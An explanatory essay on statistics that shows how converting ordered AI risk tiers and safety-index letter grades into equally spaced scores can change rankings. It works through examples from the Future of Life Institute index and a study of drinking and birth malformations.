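# Equally Spaced Scores for AI Risk Tiers and When They Mislead

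## Why ordered risk labels are turned into numbers

An ordinal scale is a set of labels with a known order but unknown distances between them. The risk labels Low, Medium, High and Critical form an ordinal scale. Critical is worse than High, and High is worse than Medium, but the labels don't specify whether the step from High to Critical is as big as the step from Low to Medium, or ten times as big.

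Much of what the public hears about AI risk comes as ordered labels. AI companies publish safety frameworks, policies that link levels of capability or risk to required safeguards, and some call the upper levels, or tiers, High and Critical. Watchdog groups give the companies letter grades. Evaluators ask people, or AI models acting as judges, to rate answers on a numbered scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared ratings on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100.

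To average risk labels such as Low and High, an analyst must first give each label a number, its score. The usual scores are 1, 2, 3, 4. The difference between two neighbouring scores is a gap, and scores whose gaps are all the same size have equal spacing. Scores that rise with the tiers are increasing scores, whatever the size of their gaps, and they all preserve the order of the labels. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that a researcher could replace the codes 1 to 5 on a satisfaction question with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 and lose no information. Choosing 1, 2, 3, 4 adds a claim that the labels did not contain, that the steps between tiers are equal.

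### Who does this, and what for

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) illustrates the whole procedure. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety. It converted the grades to numbers using the American grade-point system, in which an A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A− as 3.7, a B+ as 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. It then averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and averaged the six domain scores to get one score per company. The institute's web page for the same edition lists equally spaced values of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for whole letter grades.

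The numbers let the institute rank companies that have the same letter grade. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C overall, but OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, so OpenAI ranks second, behind Anthropic at 2.66, and Google DeepMind ranks third. The numbers also make trends easier to see. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. Anthropic's score barely changed over the year and the other two rose, but only Google DeepMind's letter grade changed, from C− to C.

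Researchers also convert labels to numbers because many familiar statistical tests use averages. In a clinical trial, for instance, a doctor may rate each patient on a scale from "very improved" to "very deteriorated". Sampson (1993), in *Some Applications of Monotone Transformations in Statistics*, describes equally spaced scores as one of the standard ways to analyse such ratings, but calls the choice "in some sense arbitrary". The practice is widespread. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at every article in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the name for the common agree-to-disagree question format, and found that all those analysing ordinal data treated the codes as if the distances between them were real.

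Practice is more mixed in human-computer interaction research. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from the field's main conference and found 257 tests comparing several groups or factors on ordinal data. Seventy-one were analyses of variance, which compare averages, and 126 used only ranks. The remaining 60 used a procedure with "rank" in its name that begins by averaging the raw codes, so they also relied on the assumption about distances. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) report in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that AI leaderboards routinely treat judges' ordinal scores as equally spaced, an assumption their own model drops.

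### What survives a change of scores

The standard account of which arithmetic is valid on a scale comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A British scientific committee had argued for seven years about whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, and its members ended about as divided as they began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed an easier question: in what ways can we change the numbers on a scale and still use it for the same purpose?

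Stevens distinguished four levels of measurement by which changes to the numbers are harmless. On a nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, the numbers are only names, and any relabelling is harmless if different things keep different names. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, any change that preserves the order is harmless. An interval scale, such as temperature, has equal units and an arbitrary zero, so converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by one constant and adding another. A ratio scale, such as length, has a real zero, and the only harmless change is multiplication by a constant. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate. Stevens's rule is to use only statistics whose meaning does not depend on which legitimate version is chosen.

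Risk tiers are ordinal by this test. Squaring the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 1, 4, 9, 16, which preserves the order and leaves every system in the tier its evaluators assigned.

Now take two AI models that somebody has rated in four domains. Model A is Medium in all four. Model B is Low in three and Critical in the fourth. A good deal can be said about them without any scores at all:

- B has one Critical rating and A has none.
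- The highest tier is Critical for B and Medium for A.
- A is at or above Medium in every domain, B in a quarter of them.
- B is at or above High in a quarter of the domains, A in none.
- The median tier, the one in the middle when the ratings are lined up in order, is Medium for A and Low for B.

All five statements stay true under any increasing scores, because counts, maxima, medians and shares depend only on the order. The median needs some care when the two middle ratings differ. If they were Low and High, an analyst might average their scores, 1 and 3, and report a median of Medium, but Stevens ruled out this interpolation for ordinal scales because it assumes distances that nobody knows. Some work on AI harm deliberately uses only the order. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a method for assessing the severity of harms, does so partly on the ground that the distance between psychological, financial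 and physical harm may have no meaningful numerical value.

The mean behaves differently. These are the averages for the two models under three sets of increasing scores:

| Scores for Low, Medium, High, Critical | Mean for A | Mean for B | Riskier on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.00 | 1.75 | A |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | tie |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2.00 | 2.75 | B |

The ratings are identical in all three rows. To find where the order flips, write L, M and C for the scores of Low, Medium and Critical. A's mean is M, and B's mean is (3L + C)/4. B is ahead when 3L + C is greater than 4M, and subtracting 4L from both sides turns this into

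C − L > 4(M − L).

So B overtakes A once the distance from Low to Critical is more than four times the distance from Low to Medium. With equal spacing it is three times, and with 1, 2, 4, 8 it is seven times. The score for High doesn't affect the comparison, since neither model has a High rating.

Under equal spacing, raising one domain from Low to Critical counts for as much as raising three domains from Low to Medium, which a risk specialist could dispute. The Critical rating should probably count for more if Critical means that a model could help cause a mass-casualty attack and Medium means that it saves a competent person some time. But that conclusion depends on a judgement about harm, which the person who typed 1, 2, 3, 4 into a spreadsheet may never have made.

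Changing the scores can reverse the order of the two means because A has the larger share of ratings at or above Medium, while B has the larger share at or above High. Neither model's ratings dominate the other's. Sampson states the general result that when neither of two groups dominates, some increasing scores give one group the higher mean and some give it to the other.

Comparing differences or ratios of these scores is no more reliable than comparing their means. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the 2026 index is 0.38 and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is 0.27, but calling the first lead larger relies on the gaps assigned between grades. Ratios also require a real zero, so even equal spacing would not justify calling Anthropic twice as safe as Meta because its score of 2.66 is about twice Meta's 1.32. If every grade were worth one point more, with an F earning one point instead of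 zero, the gaps would stay the same but the scores would become 3.66 and 2.32, a ratio of about 1.6. In medical physics, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) likewise acknowledges that phrases like "twice the risk" lack formal validity when the underlying ratings are ordinal.

### The case for averaging anyway

Stevens wrote that strictly means ought not to be used with ordinal scales, but he allowed them "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because in many instances they had led to fruitful results. He warned that the mean is in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

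Other people thought the rule itself was wrong. *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953) attacks it with a parable. A professor sells shirt numbers from a vending machine, and the freshman team complains that its 1,600 numbers are too low. A statistician averages them over the professor's objection. The machine's numbers have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 16.0, while the freshmen's have a mean of 50.3. Whatever the shape of the distribution, a random draw of 1,600 would miss the machine's mean by that much less than once in a hundred times, so somebody has probably tampered with the machine. Shirt numbers are nominal, a level below ordinal, yet averaging them gave a sound answer.

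The argument works in the parable because the freshmen were complaining about the numbers themselves. An analyst of AI grades can use it for similar questions, such as whether one reviewer gives lower grades than the rest more often than chance would explain. The argument does not support a claim like "Model A is riskier than model B", which is about risk rather than the grades themselves.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, collect better arguments for this purpose. Louis Guttman held that analysts need a loss function, a formula for how bad each kind of error would be, rather than permission to use a statistic. This is useful for risk tiers because a regulator who would rather investigate ten harmless models than miss one Critical one has already revealed a lot about how the scores should be spaced. John Tukey observed that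 all knowledge rests on approximation and that analysts should keep the approximation in mind. Velleman and Wilkinson add that forbidden statistics have given scientifically useful results in a wide range of situations.

That record is real, but it does not establish whether a particular average is reliable. Liddell and Kruschke show that treating ordinal codes as distances can produce false effects, hide real ones, and reverse the order of two groups' means. They also find that averaging over many ordinal measurements does not fix the problem. This matters for AI indexes because the usual defence of averaging is strongest for sums of many ratings. Syiem and Velloso report wide agreement that a single rating should not be treated as a distance, but a continuing dispute about totals, which extends to an average over six domains. The sensible position seems to be Tukey's, with a condition added.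 An average of tiers is usable when there is some reason to think the gaps are roughly right, or when any gaps a reasonable person might propose would lead to the same conclusion.

### Spacing, weights and the combining rule

Arguments about spacing easily turn into arguments about weights or the combining rule. Spacing is how much worse one tier is than another, such as Critical compared with High. Weights determine how much each domain counts, for instance whether cyberattacks should count for more than persuasion. The combining rule is how the scores are then put together, such as by taking the mean or keeping only the highest.

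In the example, the first two can produce the same reversal. Keep the scores at 1, 2, 3, 4, give weight w to the domain in which B is Critical, and split the rest of the weight evenly among the other three. B's weighted mean is then 1 + 3w, while A's is still 2, so B comes out ahead as soon as w is above one third. With equal weights w is one quarter. For any scores the condition is

w × (C − L) > M − L,

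so a heavier domain and a higher score for Critical can do exactly the same job. They come apart when other models enter the comparison. A heavier weight on cyberattacks also raises a model that is merely Medium there, whereas a higher score for Critical raises every model with a Critical rating in any domain.

Weighting everything equally is also a choice. As the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building country rankings, notes, equal weighting does not mean "no weights". In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute averages six domains equally but lets each reviewer decide how to weight the indicators within a domain. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four, so if a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, one existential-safety indicator counts two and a half times as much in the overall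 score as one information-sharing indicator.

Averaging scores lets a good result in one domain make up for a bad one in another, which the OECD handbook calls compensation. Taking the highest tier prevents this, and it requires no assumption about how far apart the tiers are. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* explains how the US government uses this rule to classify its computer systems. An agency rates confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high, and the system gets the highest of the three ratings. Under this rule, model B would be Critical and model A Medium, whatever increasing scores were assigned to the tiers. But a model with one Critical rating would get the same result as a model with four.

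Some tools let the user set these things separately. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), built around the European Union's code of practice for AI, offers a choice between mean and worst-case aggregation for its safety score s. A separate setting, w, controls how much a model's measured capability c counts:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w.

Only safety counts at w = 0, and only the inverse of capability counts at w = 1. The worst-case option takes each test item's lowest score across several conditions and averages these minima, so the distances between scores still matter, despite the name.

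The formula is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, and this can undo an analyst's choice of spacing between tiers. Suppose an analyst decides that Critical should count for far more than equal spacing allows and scores the tiers 1, 2, 4 and 8. The ordinary mean ranks B above A, 2.75 to 2.00. B's geometric mean is the fourth root of 8, about 1.68, so A ranks first again with 2.00. Multiplying scores that double at each tier ranks models exactly as adding scores that rise by one does, so the analyst has unintentionally returned to equal spacing.

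## Choosing scores for ordered categories

The debate over how to space ordered categories predates AI risk ratings, and much of it comes from medicine. A researcher might sort people into light, moderate and heavy drinkers and ask whether a disease becomes more common from one group to the next. A trend test checks whether the outcome rises or falls with the scores assigned to the groups. To choose those scores, the researcher has to decide how far apart the groups are.

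### How 1, 2, 3 became the default

Frank Yates proposed a test for ordered categories in 1948. *Analysis of Singly Ordered Two-way Contingency Tables* (Rayner and Best, 2000) describes his method as a regression on equally spaced scores. William Cochran in 1954 and Peter Armitage in 1955 developed the version for yes-or-no outcomes, now called the Cochran-Armitage test.

Yates's kind of test was attractive for its power, the chance of detecting a real effect. An ordinary chi-squared test looks for any difference between the rows of a table. Agresti, Mehta and Patel (1990), in *Exact Inference for Contingency Tables with Ordered Categories*, explain that Yates's kind of test looks for a single pattern, which often makes it much more powerful. Agresti (2010), in *Analysis of Ordinal Categorical Data*, gives an invented table of four rows and four columns in which the counts shift gradually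 from one corner to the other. The ordinary test gives a P value (the probability of a result at least this strong if rows and columns were unrelated) of 0.30, while tests that use the order of the categories give about 0.001 or 0.002.

Equal spacing looked fairly harmless in this setting. If a researcher fixes the scores before looking at the outcomes, the test's false alarm rate stays at the stated level whatever the scores are, but poor scores make the test more likely to miss a real trend. Sometimes equal spacing is also a scientific hypothesis. A person can carry zero, one or two copies of a gene variant, and if each copy adds the same amount of risk, the right scores are 0, 1, 2. If one copy raises the risk as much as two, they are 0, 1, 1.

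This defence doesn't apply to averages of risk tiers. Ranking AI models by mean score isn't a test of whether two things are unrelated, so it has no false-alarm rate to preserve. Badly spaced scores can put the models in the wrong order.

Software has helped keep equal spacing the default. *The FREQ Procedure*, from the manual for the widely used statistics package SAS, explains that when categories are words, the program scores them by position, with 1 for the first row and 2 for the second. An analyst who enters Low, Medium, High and Critical and asks for a trend test therefore gets equally spaced scores without typing a number. The scores also depend on the order of the rows, so in an alphabetical table Critical would score 1, High 2, Low 3 and Medium 4. The language R has a similar default. In the example code on R Documentation's *Maternal Drinking and Congenital Sex Organ Malformation*,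 the trend test uses equally spaced scores when the user supplies none.

Graubard and Korn gave a well-known but modest defence of the default of equal spacing in *Choice of Column Scores for Testing Independence in Ordered 2 × K Contingency Tables* (1987). They advised researchers to use reasonable scores wherever possible, and equal spacing when no choice was apparent. They were more worried about rank-based scores, which look safer because nobody has to choose them. Their example was a study of drinking in pregnancy.

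### Three answers from the same births

The study asked women who had passed their first trimester how much they drank, and later recorded whether their babies had malformations. Chen and Wang (2014), in *The Assignment of Scores Procedure for Ordinal Categorical Data*, reprint the counts for malformations of the sex organs, 93 of them in 32,574 births:

| Drinks per day | Births | Malformations | Rate per 1,000 |
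|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,114 | 48 | 2.8 |
| Less than 1 | 14,502 | 38 | 2.6 |
| 1–2 | 793 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 3–5 | 127 | 1 | 7.9 |
| 6 or more | 38 | 1 | 26.3 |

The rate looks as if it climbs with heavier drinking, but the last two rows contain one affected baby each. To test for a trend, give each mother the score of her drinking level, give each baby a 1 or a 0 for having a malformation or not, and compute the correlation r between the two. The test statistic is

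M² = (n − 1)r²,

where n is the number of births. If drinking and malformations were unrelated, M² would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. (The Cochran–Armitage statistic is nr², which makes no visible difference with this many births.)

One natural score for each category is its midpoint, (lower limit + upper limit)/2. This gives 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 4 drinks for the first four levels. The top level has no upper limit, so its score has to be a guess. Graubard and Korn used 7.

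With these scores, the average over all births is 0.283 drinks a day. If drinking made no difference, the scores of the 93 affected babies' mothers should add up to about 93 × 0.283 = 26.3. They add up to 37.5, an excess of 11.2. Dividing this excess by the square root of the product of two sums of squares, 6,697 for the drinking scores and 92.7 for the malformations, gives a correlation of r = 0.0142. M² is then 32,573 × 0.0142², or 6.57.

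Equal spacing replaces the midpoints with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Midrank scores come from lining up all the births in order of drinking and giving everyone in a category the average position of that category:

midrank = births in all lower categories + (births in this category + 1)/2.

The 17,114 abstainers occupy positions 1 to 17,114, so each of them scores 8,557.5. These are the results for the three sets of scores:

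| Method | Scores | r | M² | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 4, 7 | 0.0142 | 6.57 | 0.010 |
| Equal spacing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.0075 | 1.83 | 0.18 |
| Midranks | 8,557.5; 24,365.5; 32,013; 32,473; 32,555.5 | 0.0033 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

All P values here are two-sided and come from the chi-squared distribution. Chen and Wang's table mixes one-sided and two-sided values, so some of its entries look smaller than they should.

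From the same births in the same ordered categories, a researcher who used midpoints as scores would report evidence that drinking raises the risk, while one who used midranks would report nothing of interest.

The answers differ because very few women drank a lot, and the choice of scores determines how much influence those few have. The top level had 38 women, about one in 860. With midpoint scores, they account for 26% of the total spread in the drinking scores (the sum of squared distances from the mean). With equally spaced scores they account for 4%, and with midranks less than 0.5%.

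The spacing at the bottom of the scale matters as well. Abstainers and light drinkers (less than one drink a day) make up 97% of the births, and the light drinkers had a slightly lower rate of malformations. The step between these two groups covers 7% of the range of scores under midpoints, 25% under equal spacing and 66% under midranks. The midrank test therefore mostly compares abstainers with light drinkers, whose malformation rates differ only slightly.

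The midpoint result is more fragile than its P value suggests because it depends heavily on one baby. If drinking made no difference, the expected number of malformations at the top level would be 0.11, but there was one. With a score of 7, that case accounts for more than half of the excess of 11.2. If the baby had been born without the malformation, M² would fall from 6.57 to 1.06 and P would rise to 0.30. The guess of 7 matters much less, since M² is 5.99 with a top score of 6 and 7.88 with a top score of 10, both above the usual cutoff.

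Midpoints may still be the right choice. If alcohol does harm in proportion to the amount a woman drinks, drinks per day is the right scale, whatever the P value. Whether the risk rises in a straight line with the number of drinks needs a separate test. But the argument for midpoints has to come from biology, because one birth is too little evidence to settle the choice.

### The case against midranks

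Agresti, Mehta and Patel point out that using midranks for a two-row table gives the Wilcoxon test, a standard way to compare two groups without assuming a bell curve. Midranks don't depend on the numbers that anyone gave the categories, and SAS describes the resulting analyses as nonparametric. However, midranks still impose a spacing between the categories.

They don't. Subtracting one midrank from the next gives a simple formula for the gap:

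gap = (number in this category + number in the next)/2.

The distance between two adjacent categories is therefore the average number of people in them. In the drinking data, the step from zero to less than one drink is 15,808, and the step from 3–5 drinks to six or more is 82.5, about 190 times smaller. This spacing is implausible as a measure of differences in alcohol consumption. As Rayner and Best summarise it, Graubard and Korn object that rank scores may not give enough weight to extreme categories.

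Midrank scores are poorly suited to risk tiers because they put rare tiers close together, and the most serious tier should also be the rarest. Suppose an evaluator has made 100 assessments: 60 Low, 30 Medium, 8 High and 2 Critical. The midranks, or average ranks within each tier, are 30.5, 75.5, 94.5 and 99.5, so the step from Low to Medium is nine times as large as the step from High to Critical. If the evaluator then assesses another 100 models and rates them all Low, the first step becomes 19 times as large as the last, although no tier's definition has changed.

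Ridits are midranks on a scale from 0 to 1. A category's ridit is the average of the share of observations at or below it and the share below it. Abstainers make up 52.5% of the births and are the lowest category, so their ridit is half of that, 0.263. Rescaling doesn't change a correlation, so ridits give the same M² as midranks, 0.35. A group's mean ridit is the probability that a random member of it ranks above a random member of the reference population, counting ties as half. Ridits are therefore a good choice for asking whether one company's models usually land in higher tiers than another's, which is a different question from whether they are more dangerous on average.

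When every category holds the same number of observations, the midrank gaps are all equal, so the method gives the same answer as 1, 2, 3, 4. This helps explain an earlier finding that Aktas and Wu (2015) cite in *Marginal Homogeneity Model for Ordered Categories with Open Ends*: the choice of scores makes little difference in well-balanced data but can make a large one when the counts are very uneven or the end categories are open. Aktas and Wu are hard to follow on midranks. They call them very useful when the counts differ a lot, then say they can be very unreasonable when the counts are far from uniform. The drinking data support the second statement.

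They propose taking each category's midpoint, subtracting the median and dividing by half the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the data). This changes the zero point and the unit but not the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. In their worked example, each category is five units wide, so the new scores are equally spaced.

### Scores from an assumed distribution

Perhaps the tiers are slices of something continuous that nobody can observe directly. A hidden quantity, such as a model's true ability to help with a cyberattack, might pass one cut-off and become Medium, then pass another and become High. If the analyst is willing to assume how the hidden quantity is distributed, the share of cases in each tier fixes the cut-offs, and the score of a tier is the average of the hidden quantity between its two cut-offs. Chen and Wang show that this is approximately

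score = G⁻¹(ridit),

where G⁻¹ converts a share of the population into the value that this share falls below. For a normal distribution, a ridit of 0.5 becomes 0 and a ridit of 0.975 becomes 1.96.

If the hidden quantity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula returns the ridits themselves. So a researcher who uses ridits to avoid assumptions gets the same scores as one who assumes a uniform distribution. Chen and Wang also try four other distributions on the drinking data. The P values here are two-sided again:

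| Assumed distribution | Share of the range between 0 and less than 1 drink | M² | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (ridits) | 66% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Normal | 34% | 1.46 | 0.23 |
| Logistic | 25% | 2.22 | 0.14 |
| Exponential | 15% | 4.34 | 0.037 |
| Lognormal | 6% | 8.02 | 0.005 |

The trend looks stronger the closer a distribution places abstainers and light drinkers to each other. The lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, gives an even smaller P value than midpoints do.

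Chen and Wang recommend the exponential or lognormal scores here, partly because the lognormal has the smallest P value, which they take as a sign that it fits skewed data well. But a small P value shows only that the scores line up with the malformations, and a researcher who tries five distributions and keeps the most significant one will find trends in noise far more than 5% of the time. Conradie (1999), in *Assigning scores when modelling ordinal data*, similarly warns against judging a model of ordinal data only by how well it fits and ignoring whether the scores are relevant. Chen and Wang argue more convincingly that the exponential scores give a result fairly close to that of the midpoints, which are based on actual numbers of drinks. But when real midpoints are available, there seems to be no need for the exponential scores.

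The method makes more sense when there is independent evidence about the distribution, as there is for incomes, but there is very little for AI capability. The method also shares the weakness of midranks, because the cut-offs depend on which cases are in the sample.

### Estimating the spacing

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the gaps along with everything else. Fernandez, Liu and Costilla (2019), in *A method for ordinal outcomes*, recommend the ordered stereotype model, which the statistician J. A. Anderson introduced in 1984. Here the ordered categories are the outcome, and the model predicts them from other variables x:

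log[P(category k) / P(category 1)] = α_k + φ_k × βx.

The left side is the log of the odds of being in category k instead of the lowest category. The α terms reflect how common each category is, and β measures the effect of x. The φ terms are the scores, with the lowest fixed at 0 and the highest at 1. The scores in between must stay in order, and their values are estimated from the data.

Fernandez and colleagues estimated the scores from course feedback by 70 statistics students, who answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Equally spaced scores would be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, but the estimates were 0, 0.252, 0.748, 0.946 and 1. The step from "disagree" to "neither agree nor disagree" was about nine times as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

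φ measures how well the predictors tell the categories apart, not the psychological distance between the answers. "Agree" and "strongly agree" came out close because knowing the student and the question did little to predict which of the two the student would pick. With other predictors, the spacing could be different. If someone fitted the model to AI risk tiers using training compute as the predictor, and AI models in the High and Critical tiers had used similar amounts of compute, the two tiers would get nearly the same score. That similarity in compute would not justify treating a Critical model as no worse than a High one.

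The estimates also need a lot of data. In a second example, Fernandez and colleagues used a tobacco-knowledge scale from 1,600 seventh-grade students in Los Angeles. After they merged its eight levels into four, the estimated scores were 0, 0.197, 0.878 and 1, with standard errors of 0.114 and 0.121 for the middle two. The paper prints intervals of only one standard error on each side. Ordinary 95% intervals run from roughly −0.03 to 0.42 and from 0.64 to 1.12, so, taken one at a time, they include the equally spaced values of 0.333 and 0.667. Although the scores look very uneven, even 1,600 students were not enough to estimate the gaps very precisely. Few collections of AI risk ratings are anywhere near that size.

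Small samples can put the categories in the wrong order unless the model enforces the right one. In *Order-Restricted Score Parameters in Association Models for Contingency Tables*, Agresti, Chuang and Kezouh (1987) scored the severity of disturbed dreams in 223 boys and got 0.189, −0.061, −0.008 and −0.120. The scores should fall from each level to the next, but the third is higher than the second. When they imposed the order, the two middle levels tied at −0.034, and the model fitted almost as well. They warn against treating such a tie as proof that two categories are the same, since a larger sample would often separate them.

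### Scores from judged losses

None of these methods measures how bad each tier is, which is usually what an average risk rating is supposed to reflect. An analyst can instead ask people directly, in the spirit of Guttman's loss function. The analyst sets Low to 0 and Medium to 1, then asks how many Medium ratings would be as bad as one High rating and how many would be as bad as one Critical. If the answers are 4 and 20, the scores are 0, 1, 4 and 20.

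On these scores, model B from the earlier example averages 5 and model A averages 1.

A second question can check the first. If the same person says that one Critical is as bad as two Highs, this implies a score of 8 for Critical instead of 20, and the person has to reconsider. Experts will also give different numbers, perhaps wildly different ones when the top tier involves mass casualties. It is better to show that disagreement than to hide it behind an equally spaced score of 4. For decisions that rely on verbal ratings, *Using scoring functions* proposes several other ways to score terms that people don't understand as evenly spaced.

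The obvious drawback of judged losses is that someone has to defend them. Averaging them also requires assuming that harms add up, so that four Medium ratings in different domains are four times as bad as one. Averaging any scores, including equally spaced ones, requires the same assumption.

### When to fall back on equal spacing

In *Assigning scores for ordered categorical responses*, Fernández, Liu and colleagues (2020) set out to show "the dangers of assigning equally spaced scores" and propose using the spacing estimated by the stereotype model instead. Three of the same researchers wrote the 2019 paper, which says that if practitioners know something about the scores, assigning them might be the best way to analyse the data. Graubard and Korn would agree. The two groups disagree only when nothing is known about the spacing, in which case Graubard and Korn would use 1, 2, 3, and Fernández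 and colleagues would estimate the gaps.

In Graubard and Korn's tables, the ordered categories are usually a cause, such as level of drinking, and the researcher wants a single test of whether a yes-or-no outcome becomes more likely as the level rises. Fernández and colleagues instead have an ordered outcome and want to model how several variables affect it.

In one set of simulations in the 2019 paper, two variables affected an ordered outcome independently. The test was how often each method wrongly reported an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depended on the other. The error rate should have been 5%. With three categories and 500 observations, linear regression on equally spaced scores reached 29% in the worst case, while the stereotype model stayed near 5%. With five categories and most responses near the top of the scale, linear regression reached 94%.

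These alarming numbers came from fitting a straight line to a scale with a top and a bottom. Someone already in the highest category can't go any higher, so a second cause appears to have less effect on that person, and this shows up in the regression as a false interaction. The researchers had set the true φ scores to be equally spaced, so unequal spacing was not the cause, and better scores alone would not fix the problem.

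Equal spacing did much better at the simpler task of detecting a single effect. When the true scores were 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 and the effect was weak, linear regression on equally spaced scores detected it 57% of the time, against 63% for the stereotype model. With a somewhat stronger effect, both detected it about 96% of the time. When the data came from a linear model, both methods found false interactions close to 5% of the time.

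So Graubard and Korn's fallback seems right for a single trend test when the scores are fixed in advance and the categories have no measured quantity behind them. It is safest when the categories hold similar numbers of observations. Fernández and colleagues are right when the ordered categories are the outcome, the sample is large, and the predictors are informative, especially if the researcher cares about interactions. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the model can't estimate the scores well when the predictors carry little information.

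An average of AI risk tiers usually fits neither case. There may be no outcome to test and no predictors to estimate scores from, and there are often few ratings. But there is usually a basis for choosing scores, because experts can judge the loss at each tier when a safety framework describes what tiers such as Medium and Critical mean. They can base scores on those losses and check whether equally spaced scores give the same ranking. If the rankings differ, they have to justify the gaps they chose or report the smallest and largest results that any increasing scores could give, as Kimeldorf, Sampson and Whitaker (1992) do in *Min and Max Scorings for Two-Sample Ordinal Data*.

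## Testing whether equal steps have equal effects

If an outcome, such as the chance of an incident, changes by the same amount from each tier to the next, then 1, 2, 3, 4 are good scores for predicting it. A linearity test checks whether the changes are equal. It is easy to confuse with a trend test, which only checks whether the outcome tends to rise or fall with the scores. A trend can be strong even when the steps are very unequal, so a significant trend is no evidence that the spacing is right.

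The documentation for brms, a statistics package for the language R, has a simulated example. One hundred imaginary people report which of four income classes they belong to and how satisfied they are with life, from 0 to 100. The first step up in income adds 30 points on average and the last adds 5. A straight line through equally spaced scores still finds a rise of 14.4 points per class, with a 95% interval from 12.6 to 16.1. The trend is beyond doubt, but the line misses the estimate for every class by five points or more:

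| Income | True average | Estimated class by class | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $20,000 | 30 | 30.6 | 38.3 |
| $20,000–40,000 | 60 | 60.3 | 52.6 |
| $40,000–100,000 | 70 | 72.1 | 67.0 |
| Above $100,000 | 75 | 75.0 | 81.4 |

A trend test doesn't even establish that the outcome rises at every step, as *Tests of trend between disease outcomes and ordinal covariates* (Brownstein and Cai, 2019) warns. *Issues of methods and interpretation in the National Cancer Institute formaldehyde cohort* (Marsh, Morfeld and colleagues, 2014) discusses an American study that divided factory workers into four groups by their total exposure to formaldehyde and compared their death rates from a rare throat cancer. From the unexposed group to the most exposed, the rates relative to the second group were 1.87, 1.00, 0.86 and 2.94. The study reported trend P values of 0.06 and 0.07, which are close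 to significance, even though the death rate fell twice before it rose.

Marsh and colleagues object that the trend test assumed a straight line between exposure and the logarithm of the rate ratio, and that nobody had shown that the line fit the data. Three of the four researchers worked for chemical companies, which have an interest in the answer, but their statistical objection is sound. The four ratios are based on ten deaths, too few to establish either a straight line or a U shape.

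### Splitting the chi-squared statistic

For a yes-or-no outcome, the classical linearity test takes an ordinary chi-squared statistic and removes the part due to the trend. Suppose there are k ordered levels. Level i has n_i observations, a score x_i and a proportion p_i with the outcome, and the overall proportion is p. The ordinary statistic is

X² = Σ n_i (p_i − p)² / [p(1 − p)].

Now fit a straight line to the proportions by least squares, counting each level in proportion to its size:

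p̂_i = p + b(x_i − x̄),

where x̄ is the average score and b is the slope. The distance from the overall proportion to an observed one has two parts, from the overall proportion to the line and from the line to the observation. Their squares add up exactly over the whole table:

X² = Σ n_i (p̂_i − p)² / [p(1 − p)] + Σ n_i (p_i − p̂_i)² / [p(1 − p)].

The first term is the Cochran–Armitage trend statistic, which has one degree of freedom. The second measures departure from linearity and has k − 2 degrees of freedom, so together they have the k − 1 of the ordinary test. With only two levels, departure from linearity can't be tested because a line passes through any two points.

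The drinking study from the previous section shows the split at work. UCLA OARC's *An Introduction to Categorical Analysis by Alan Agresti, Chapter 2*, a set of computer solutions to a textbook, gives a total of 12.08 on four degrees of freedom (P = 0.017). Subtracting each trend statistic leaves the departure:

| Scores | Trend (1 degree of freedom) | Departure (3 degrees of freedom) | P for departure |
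|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints | 6.57 | 5.51 | 0.14 |
| Equal spacing | 1.83 | 10.25 | 0.017 |
| Midranks | 0.35 | 11.73 | 0.008 |

The total doesn't depend on the scores, so scores that increase the trend component reduce the departure component by the same amount. The departure is significant at the usual 5% level with equally spaced scores but not with midpoints. At six or more drinks a day, the observed rate was 26.3 malformations per 1,000 births, compared with predictions of 5.3 from the line fitted to equally spaced scores and 14.1 from the line fitted to midpoints.

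### The trouble with sparse tables

Like the trend, the departure from equal spacing depends heavily on the one affected baby at the top level. That level contributes 7.3 of the total of 12.08, and 5.9 of the 10.25 that measures the departure. If this baby had been born without the malformation, the departure would have been 4.35, with a P value of 0.23.

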